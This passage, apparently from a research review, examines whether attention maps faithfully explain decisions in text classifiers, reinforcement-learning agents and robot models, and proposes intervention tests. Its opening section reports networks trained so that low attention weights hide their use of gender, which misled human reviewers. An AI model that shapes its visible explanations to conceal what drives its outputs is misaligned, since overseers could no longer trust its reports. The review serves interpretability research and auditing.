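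Pruthi and colleagues identified how two simpler networks kept their accuracy despite low attention weights on the pronouns. An LSTM passed information about the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention layer. The LSTM still classified more than 99% of the texts correctly when the team set the pronouns' attention weights to zero after training. A network without an LSTM could not pass information between words this way. It instead learned longer vectors for the pronouns, which compensated for their low weights, and setting those weights to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The paper does not trace how BERT kept its accuracy.

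The attention maps also misled people. Three graduate students reviewed predictions of whether someone was a physician or a surgeon, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. All the networks used gender to reach about 96% accuracy. With ordinary attention, the students suspected that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When the attention weights hid the use of gender, they suspected it in none, and they rated the highlighting almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). Three people are a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

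A network can therefore use an input even when its attention weight is low. The experiment does not show that this happens in networks that are not trained to produce it. It adds to the earlier concern about gaze training, because it shows that a loss on attention weights can change the weights without changing which inputs the network uses.

### The size of the value vectors

Ordinary transformers can produce misleading weights even without such a penalty. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the length of each vector matters as much as its weight. A vector of length 5 with a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.5, which is more than the 0.09 contributed by a vector of length 0.1 with a weight of 0.9.

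Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the product instead:

$$\text{contribution of token } j \text{ to token } i = \|\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\|$$

The function $f$ multiplies the token's value vector by the head's output matrix. In BERT, the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage received very high weights but had short vectors, so they contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for these tokens but only −0.06 for ordinary words, so the weights were most misleading for a few special tokens.

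Length is not enough either, because vectors can cancel. If two tokens contribute vectors of length 0.5 and 0.4 in opposite directions, their sum has length 0.1. *Contribution Weights* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how far each token's contribution points in the direction of the head's output. In intervention tests on several language models, this measure identified the important tokens more accurately than attention-based measures.

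### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a great deal of attention although they carry little content. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. In vision transformers, patches of plain background can also be attention sinks.

Softmax helps to explain this because it forces a head's weights to sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to add. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes how a network can learn a token with a value vector close to zero, so that a head can put its weight there and barely change the output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured these vectors in language models and found them 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value vector in the same head.

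The weight on a sink still has a function. If token 0 is the sink and $v_0 \approx 0$, the head's output is

$$\sum_{j\ge 0} A_j v_j \;\approx\; (1-A_0)\sum_{j\ge 1}\frac{A_j}{1-A_0}\,v_j$$

The sum on the right is ordinary attention over the other tokens, scaled by $1-A_0$, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out. A weight of 0.95 on the sink reduces the head's contribution to 5% of its full strength. The sink's weight therefore indicates how active the head is, not whether the sink's content matters. Sinks can also be necessary. In models that process sound and video, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that an intervention that moved attention away from the sinks worsened performance.

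Sinks also make attention collapse harder to diagnose. Attention entropy alone cannot distinguish a head that puts nearly all its weight on a sink from one that puts it on a misleading cue, because the entropy is very low in both cases.

### Averaging over heads

Many attention maps show the average over all the heads in a layer. Like average entropy, this can hide the one head that matters. If one of eight heads gives the coin a weight of 0.96 and the others give it none, the average is 0.12, almost the same as the 0.125 that even attention over eight tokens would give.

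*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a language model that had to find an answer in a text. One head attended almost entirely to the answer, while others involved in the same computation also attended to other tokens. The earlier translation experiments showed that networks can often lose many of their heads with little effect, so choosing the head with the clearest attention map would not guarantee a faithful explanation.

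One solution is to measure how much each head affects the prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) replaces a head's output with its output from a different input and records how much the prediction changes. It then scores each token by multiplying this effect by the token's attention weight and the length of its value vector.

### Following attention through the layers

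As the path counts for sparse masks showed, information about the enemy can reach the player's token through the coin's token. A high weight on the coin in the last layer may therefore reflect information about the enemy. The attention weights also leave out any information that the residual connections carry.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace these routes back to the input. Rollout averages the heads in each layer and mixes the resulting table of weights $W$ equally with the identity matrix $I$, which again represents the residual connections:

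$$A^\ell = 0.5\,W^\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A^L \cdots A^2 A^1$$

Unlike in the path count, each path now has a weight, which is the product of the weights along it.

Take three tokens (player, coin and enemy, in that order) and two layers. In the first layer, the player's token gives 0.8 of its weight to itself and 0.2 to the coin. The coin's token gives 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to the enemy, and the enemy's token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the player's token gives 0.1 to itself and 0.9 to the coin. Mixing in the residual connections changes that last row to 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and the rollout for the player's token is

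$$\begin{pmatrix}0.55&0.45&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1&0\\0&0.6&0.4\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.495&0.325&0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

From the last layer alone, the player's token appears to depend mostly on the coin and not at all on the enemy. Rollout attributes about half to the player's own token, a third to the coin and 18% to the enemy.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the attention scores. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 with ordinary attention and 0.71 with rollout. Ordinary attention reached 0.69 in the first layer, before much information had mixed between words. But on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, here trained to recognise sentiment, the last layer's correlation with gradients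 was only 0.09 for ordinary attention and 0.13 for rollout, so the success on verbs may not carry over to other tasks.

Rollout is limited because it assumes that the residual connection always carries half the information, and it leaves out the lengths of value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) replaces the assumed half with a share measured from vector lengths.

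Rollout also gives more weight to early tokens when a mask prevents attention to later ones, as in policies that attend over past time steps. If each of three steps attends evenly to itself and all earlier steps, rollout over two layers for the third step assigns 0.32 to the first step and 0.24 to the second, even though the third step attends equally to both in each layer. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before applying rollout to masked networks.

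### Weights have no sign

An attention weight is always positive, even when the token counts against the output. Suppose a restaurant review calls the service good but the food horrible, and a network classifies the review as negative. A high weight on "good" does not mean that the word supported this classification.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, turned this into a test. They take the input $x^*$ with the largest explanation score in absolute value, remove it and measure the loss of confidence in the predicted class $\hat y$:

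$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

The explanation fails if the score it gives a word and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. For example, if removing "good" raises confidence in the negative class from 0.80 to 0.90, $\Delta C$ is −0.10, so a positive score for "good" is a violation.

Multiplying each weight by its gradient is one way to add a sign. For a single attention layer followed by a linear output $y = u \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, the calculation is simple:

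$$\alpha_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_j} = \alpha_j\,(u \cdot v_j)$$

This is exactly what token $j$ adds to the output. It depends on the length and direction of the value vector as well as the weight, and it is negative if the token counts against the output. The table shows how often different scores failed Liu's test.

| Explanation score | Restaurant and business reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
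|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Both the sign and the size of the gradient helped, and using them together worked best. However, the advantage was smaller in transformers, and almost every method failed more often as the team added layers.

In a deep network, the product of weight and gradient estimates only the effect of small changes. For example, the relational agent described in the first section keeps the largest value of each feature across the image. A cell with the second-largest value has a gradient of zero for that feature, even though the network would use its value if the largest were removed.

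*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) extends the idea across layers. It combines gradients with relevance scores for each head and produces a separate map for each possible class. In a policy, this would allow separate maps for going left and going right. The method removes negative contributions, so the maps don't show which inputs counted against a choice.

The violation test is also narrow. It checks only the highest-scoring input, so an explanation can pass while ranking all the others wrongly. It also treats a drop in confidence of 0.001 the same as one of 0.5. Removing an input for the test can produce unfamiliar inputs, a problem Liu and colleagues tried to limit by averaging over three ways of removing it.

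### Recent tests on language models

In large language models, average attention can be almost the same when the model succeeds and when it fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a model that had been told not to use a certain word. The share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it, and the share on "do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, so they could hide a difference in a single head.

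Attention patterns can still contain useful information. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they can help distinguish a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the attention weights of different heads to predict the effect of removing part of the text. The method learns how much each head should count and matches the quality of earlier methods that need much more computation. This is good evidence that attention can support an explanation once researchers have calibrated it against actual removals, but it does not justify reading the weights directly as an explanation.

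Removal can also miss information that these models use, as it missed the LSTM's use of pronouns. To test how much a step in a model's written reasoning matters, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets all attention to that step to zero and rescales the remaining weights. The method leaves the keys and values of later steps unchanged, and these may already contain information from the removed step, so it can underestimate how much that step mattered.

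Training can make removal tests more natural by including inputs with missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word to test its influence produces the kind of input the model was trained on. Token dropout could do the same for a policy if it replaced hidden tokens with the same blank token that researchers later use in the test.

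## What do tests on trained agents show about attention as an explanation?

Attention maps can help researchers find inputs that matter to an agent. But like the text models' attention weights discussed in the previous section, they are unreliable as explanations until someone tests them, and few people have. The most informative experiments change an input or block a connection and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

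### How agents differ from classifiers

Researchers can test whether an agent uses an object to choose its moves by removing the object and comparing the action probabilities just before and after the change. A change in the final score is ambiguous because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. If the score falls after an enemy is removed, the agent may have been using the enemy to choose its moves, or one changed move may have led it into an unfamiliar part of the level, where it played badly for other reasons.

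As with the text classifiers, several inputs may each be enough for the same decision. If an agent jumps whenever there is an enemy or a gap ahead, and both are present, removing just one doesn't change the decision, but removing both would.

Agents in simulated worlds also have an advantage over text models because a researcher can move an enemy inside the game and still get an ordinary screen, whereas deleting a word often leaves an unnatural sentence.

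### An agent that queries the screen

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) presents an Atari agent whose attention maps people can inspect. A vision network turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each with a key and a value vector. An LSTM chooses the actions. At each step, it produces four queries from its previous state and receives one weighted average of the value vectors for each query.

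The queries come from the agent's memory rather than from the image, so this is not self-attention. The design suits explanation better than an ordinary transformer does, because the LSTM gets information about the screen only through the attention weights. Across 57 games, the agent's median score was 407% of a human's, compared with 285% for a feed-forward agent without attention.

The team tested whether the agent was replaying memorised moves by pasting a fish into the image in Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where none appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent reacts to what is on the screen, but the paper shows only one such sequence and has no control, such as a harmless object of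 the same size.

Another test zeroed every attention weight below a tenth of the head's largest weight and rescaled the rest. Over 15 runs per game, the agent's score was 88% of its original value in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pacman, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. The agent evidently did not depend much on the many small weights, but the test does not show which of the larger ones mattered.

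The team also blurred the screen one point at a time and measured how the agent's outputs changed. In an example from Ms. Pacman, the sensitive points matched the attention maps. One attention head matched the points that affected the policy, while a head that followed paths further ahead matched those that affected the value estimate. A bright region in an attention map may therefore help explain how much reward the agent expects without explaining its next move.

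Mott and colleagues support their most striking interpretations only with pictures and videos. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they describe "trip wires", spots of attention that trigger a move when a ball or bullet crosses them. In Ms. Pacman, they describe attention as scanning possible paths for ghosts. Both interpretations are testable, for example by placing a ghost on a scanned path and then on an unscanned one at the same distance.

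A cell's position also shows only roughly where its information came from. Based on the filter sizes in the paper's appendix, each cell receives information from an area of 20 by 20 pixels through the convolutional layers, although neighbouring cells are only 8 pixels apart. A recurrent layer then passes information between neighbouring cells at every step. A bright cell may therefore contain information about an object that is next to it, or that was there several steps ago.

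### A controller that sees only ten positions

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) restricted the agent much more severely. Their network divides the screen into 529 overlapping patches and computes self-attention between them. It adds up the weight each patch receives from every patch, including itself, and selects the ten patches with the highest totals. The controller that chooses the actions receives only the positions of those ten patches, a total of 20 numbers. Selecting the top ten has no useful gradient, so the team trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm.

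In a car-racing game, the selected patches were mostly on the edges of the road, and in a shooting game they were often on fireballs. The team then changed the racing game without retraining the agents. The table compares average scores with those of a PPO agent and a "world model" agent, which acts on a compressed version of the image.

| Racing game | Ten patches | PPO | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
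| Unchanged | 914 | 865 | 901 |
| New road and grass colours | 866 | 505 | 655 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 615 | 166 |
| Red blob on the screen | 898 | 855 | 446 |

These results support the explanation that the agent steers by the edges of the road and ignores the rest. However, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit attention-based methods. When they added a fake road beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake road. When they replaced the grass with random noise, its score fell to −58.

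The failure with noise shows that the highlighted patches only partly explain the agent's behaviour. The controller receives only ten positions, but all 529 patches help to select them. If grass fills 400 patches, it contributes 76% of the total attention weight, even when none of those patches is selected. The background can therefore affect the agent's steering without appearing among the highlighted patches.

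An agent trained from scratch with the noisy background is even harder to interpret. It selected only patches of noise and never the road, yet it scored 577. Presumably the controller could use the positions of the noise patches to work out where the road was not. Someone looking at the highlighted patches might conclude that the agent was ignoring the road, when it probably relied on the road's location.

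*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) replaces the square patches with proto-objects, image regions that roughly match objects. This should make it easier to say what the agent selected, but it does not by itself show how the selection affects the action.

### Turning claims into predictions

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most affect a network's output. They found 46 claims about agents based on such maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Nine of the claims used attention maps, and none of those had been tested.

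Some claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a fixed form that names the salient object, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and the resulting behaviour. They then changed the game's internal state, so that the new screens followed the game's rules, and checked whether the maps changed as they would if the claim were true.

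The researchers tested three claims on convolutional agents trained with A2C. The first came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

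The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's location, which does not fit the idea that the agent has a general strategy of aiming at tunnels. But the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent aimed, so the agent might still aim at tunnels in both places without the saliency map showing it. Recording the paddle's movements would show whether the claim about the agent is wrong or the map is faulty.

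The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which might mean the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. All four changes affected the agent's rewards, often because it died early, so the maps had correctly highlighted an input that mattered. But the saliency of the score followed almost the same course each time. The correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27, so the maps did not show how much each change would harm the agent's performance.

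This comparison covers up to 1,000 steps of play, during which the agents reached different states. Changing the score on one saved screen and comparing the action probabilities would have measured the score's direct effect more cleanly.

The third claim was that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached, because the agent had learned to avoid nearby enemies. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlations between distance and saliency were weak and differed in sign among the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04, so the pattern people had seen while watching the game apparently did not exist.

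The maps in these experiments came from gradients, blurring and hiding objects. The agents had no attention layers, so the failures are not direct evidence against attention weights as explanations. The method still applies to attention, as does the warning that a plausible explanation of a map can fail a simple test. The method needs care with agents that have a memory, because an earlier change can affect their later responses. Restoring the same saved history before each test would avoid this.

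### Can a profile predict weaknesses?

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed agents throughout training. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards from the network's output, dividing each unit's score among its inputs according to their contributions. For each object, they added up the scores of its pixels and averaged the totals over a fixed set of 50 images. Despite the paper's title, they did not measure attention weights, and their Atari agents had no attention layers.

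Agents with equal game scores could have very different profiles. In Breakout, A2C, PPO and QR-DQN (a form of Q-learning) all reached about 400 points. The bricks received about 60% of the attribution in the QR-DQN agents but about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. The bricks also received about 60% in the agents trained with DQN, an older form of Q-learning, but these agents scored only about 200 points. The profiles clearly separated the four algorithms in three other games too.

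The team then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO were almost unaffected. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of them. The profile thus identified a weakness that the game scores did not reveal.

This is better evidence than a picture, but it comes from one game and mainly compares two families of algorithms. The Q-learning agents also learned from a replay buffer, and this or another difference could have caused both the high attribution and the sensitivity to colour. A stronger test would compare agents trained with the same algorithm to see whether those with more attribution on the bricks lose more reward.

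A second experiment used a version of Pong with an extra ball that brought no reward. Agents still gave this ball some attribution and sometimes chose to hit it. In controlled trials where an agent could reach only one of two balls, it usually chose the one with more attribution, even after the team swapped the balls' colours.

The evidence was less direct for a simulated arm that had to press coloured buttons. Agents trained with fixed buttons gave the buttons less attribution than agents trained with moving ones. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the agents trained with fixed buttons had overfitted to the arm's joint positions. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for these agents.

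### Causal tests on robot models

Recent tests on vision-language-action models are more relevant to self-attention, because these robot policies are large transformers. Most of these policies learned by imitation rather than from rewards.

*VLA-Trace* blocks all attention from the action tokens either to the image or to the instruction while the model generates an action. It compares π0.5 with OpenVLA, which generates actions one token at a time, as a language model generates text. The table shows success rates over 200 attempts per group of tasks.

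| Model and tasks | Nothing blocked | Image blocked | Instruction blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, spatial tasks | 98.5% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5, long tasks | 93.5% | 0% | 39% |
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 75.5% | 44% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 58% | 1% | 0% |

OpenVLA still completed 44% of the spatial tasks when its action tokens could not attend to the image. The instruction tokens come after the image and can attend to it before the model generates an action, so they probably passed on visual information. An attention map from the action tokens to the image would not show this route. Blocking a connection can show that it is necessary for normal performance, but not that it is sufficient.

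The location of the strongest attention was also a poor guide to what the models needed. The image patch with the most attention was on the robot or a target object in only 63% of steps for π0.5, compared with 96% for OpenVLA. But replacing the target object with background lowered π0.5's success rate by 76 percentage points on average and OpenVLA's by 48, partly because π0.5 had a higher success rate to begin with. Hiding the robot lowered OpenVLA's success rate more than hiding the target did.

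Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, compared attention with a score based on intervention. To calculate that score, they blurred random parts of the image 100 times and measured how far blurring each region moved the predicted action. They then altered irrelevant parts of the image and checked whether larger changes in each score's map went with larger changes in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for the intervention score and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention in π0.5. Attention therefore contained useful information, though less than the intervention score. The comparison somewhat favours the intervention score, because both it and the test measure changes in action after altering the image.

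The team also measured what share of the most influential regions was irrelevant background. Across 41 tasks, success rates tended to be lower where this share was larger (correlation −0.77). This was the strongest result among the five thresholds tested for "most influential". Task difficulty might also explain the correlation, since harder tasks could both lower success and make the model's responses more erratic. The method is also slow, taking 5.2 seconds per image compared with 0.08 for an ordinary prediction.

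Attention maps can also fail to show changes inside a model. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that steers a robot model by altering its internal vectors. The maps in three late layers looked almost the same with and without these alterations, and the share of attention on the target object barely changed.

Researchers can look beyond the attention weights with activation patching, which replaces a component's outputs with those from a different input, as in the previous section's test of individual heads. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies a fast approximation of this method to the outputs of attention layers in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. These outputs depend on the value vectors as well as the weights, so patching can detect an effect that leaves the weights unchanged.

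### How regularisation changes explanations

Some of the remedies in earlier sections deliberately change attention maps, so a tidy map from a network trained with them is weak evidence of which inputs drove its decisions. An entropy target produces broad attention even if the network needs only one input. Nearly all the information can still come from one token, because a token's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector.

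Training with a gaze loss concentrates the attention map where people looked, but the policy may not use what it attends to. Similarly, if a regularised policy has a clearer map than an ordinary one, researchers still need to check whether removing the highlighted input changes its actions more than the ordinary policy's.

Dropout may complicate that check. Often removing inputs during training can lead a network to learn several cues for the same action, so removing one cue may change little even if the network normally uses it. It is then more important to test removing cues in combination.

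Echchahed and Castro express a common view that sparse representations make it easier to see which features determine an agent's decisions. Hard masks partly support this view because they give closed connections a weight of exactly zero. If no open path leads from a token to the output, the token's contents cannot affect the action while the mask stays the same.

That guarantee holds only for a fixed mask, and in the policies of Horsch and colleagues the mask depends on the tokens. A wall token may have no open path, but replacing the wall with an enemy could open a connection and change the action. The masks are also random, so a connection that is closed in one pass may be open in the next. A path count must include every residual connection, or it may be zero when a path exists.

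Excluding a token also does not exclude the pixels beneath it, because the convolutional network has already mixed neighbouring regions. With the filter sizes in Mott's agent, a single pixel can affect up to nine cells even before the recurrent layer spreads the information. To rule out an enemy's influence, researchers would have to show that no token containing information about the enemy has a path to the output.

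Horsch and colleagues show example maps from dodgeball in which the sparse policy attends mainly to the agent's surroundings, while the ordinary policy also attends to distant enemies. The sparsity loss would have reduced the number of connections whatever the policy had learned, but it did not specify which ones to keep. The location of the remaining attention therefore suggests which inputs the policy relies on, a hypothesis that the removal test proposed earlier could check.

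### Testing an explanation of an action

Madsen and colleagues give two conditions for a faithful explanation. It must predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that the model learned to handle in training. Together with the experiments above, these conditions suggest a short procedure:

1. State the claim as a prediction. "The agent attends to the enemy" is too vague. "Removing the enemy will lower the probability of jumping from 0.9 to below 0.5" can turn out to be wrong.
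2. Save the state of the game and the agent's memory. Change the suspected input inside the game if possible, and otherwise edit the image in a way that resembles the training data.
3. Compare the action probabilities immediately, before the agent's next move changes what it sees. If the agent samples masks or other random numbers, average over many draws. Measure the effect on the return separately.
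4. Make a change of similar size to an input that should not matter. If the action changes just as much, the agent may simply be reacting to an unfamiliar image.
5. Remove plausible substitutes one at a time and then together, in case several inputs are each enough for the action.
6. If the claim concerns attention and not just the input, block attention to the relevant tokens while leaving the image unchanged. If removing the object changes the action but blocking attention does not, the information is taking another route.
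7. Repeat the test on states that played no part in forming the claim, and on agents trained from other random seeds if the claim is about the training method.
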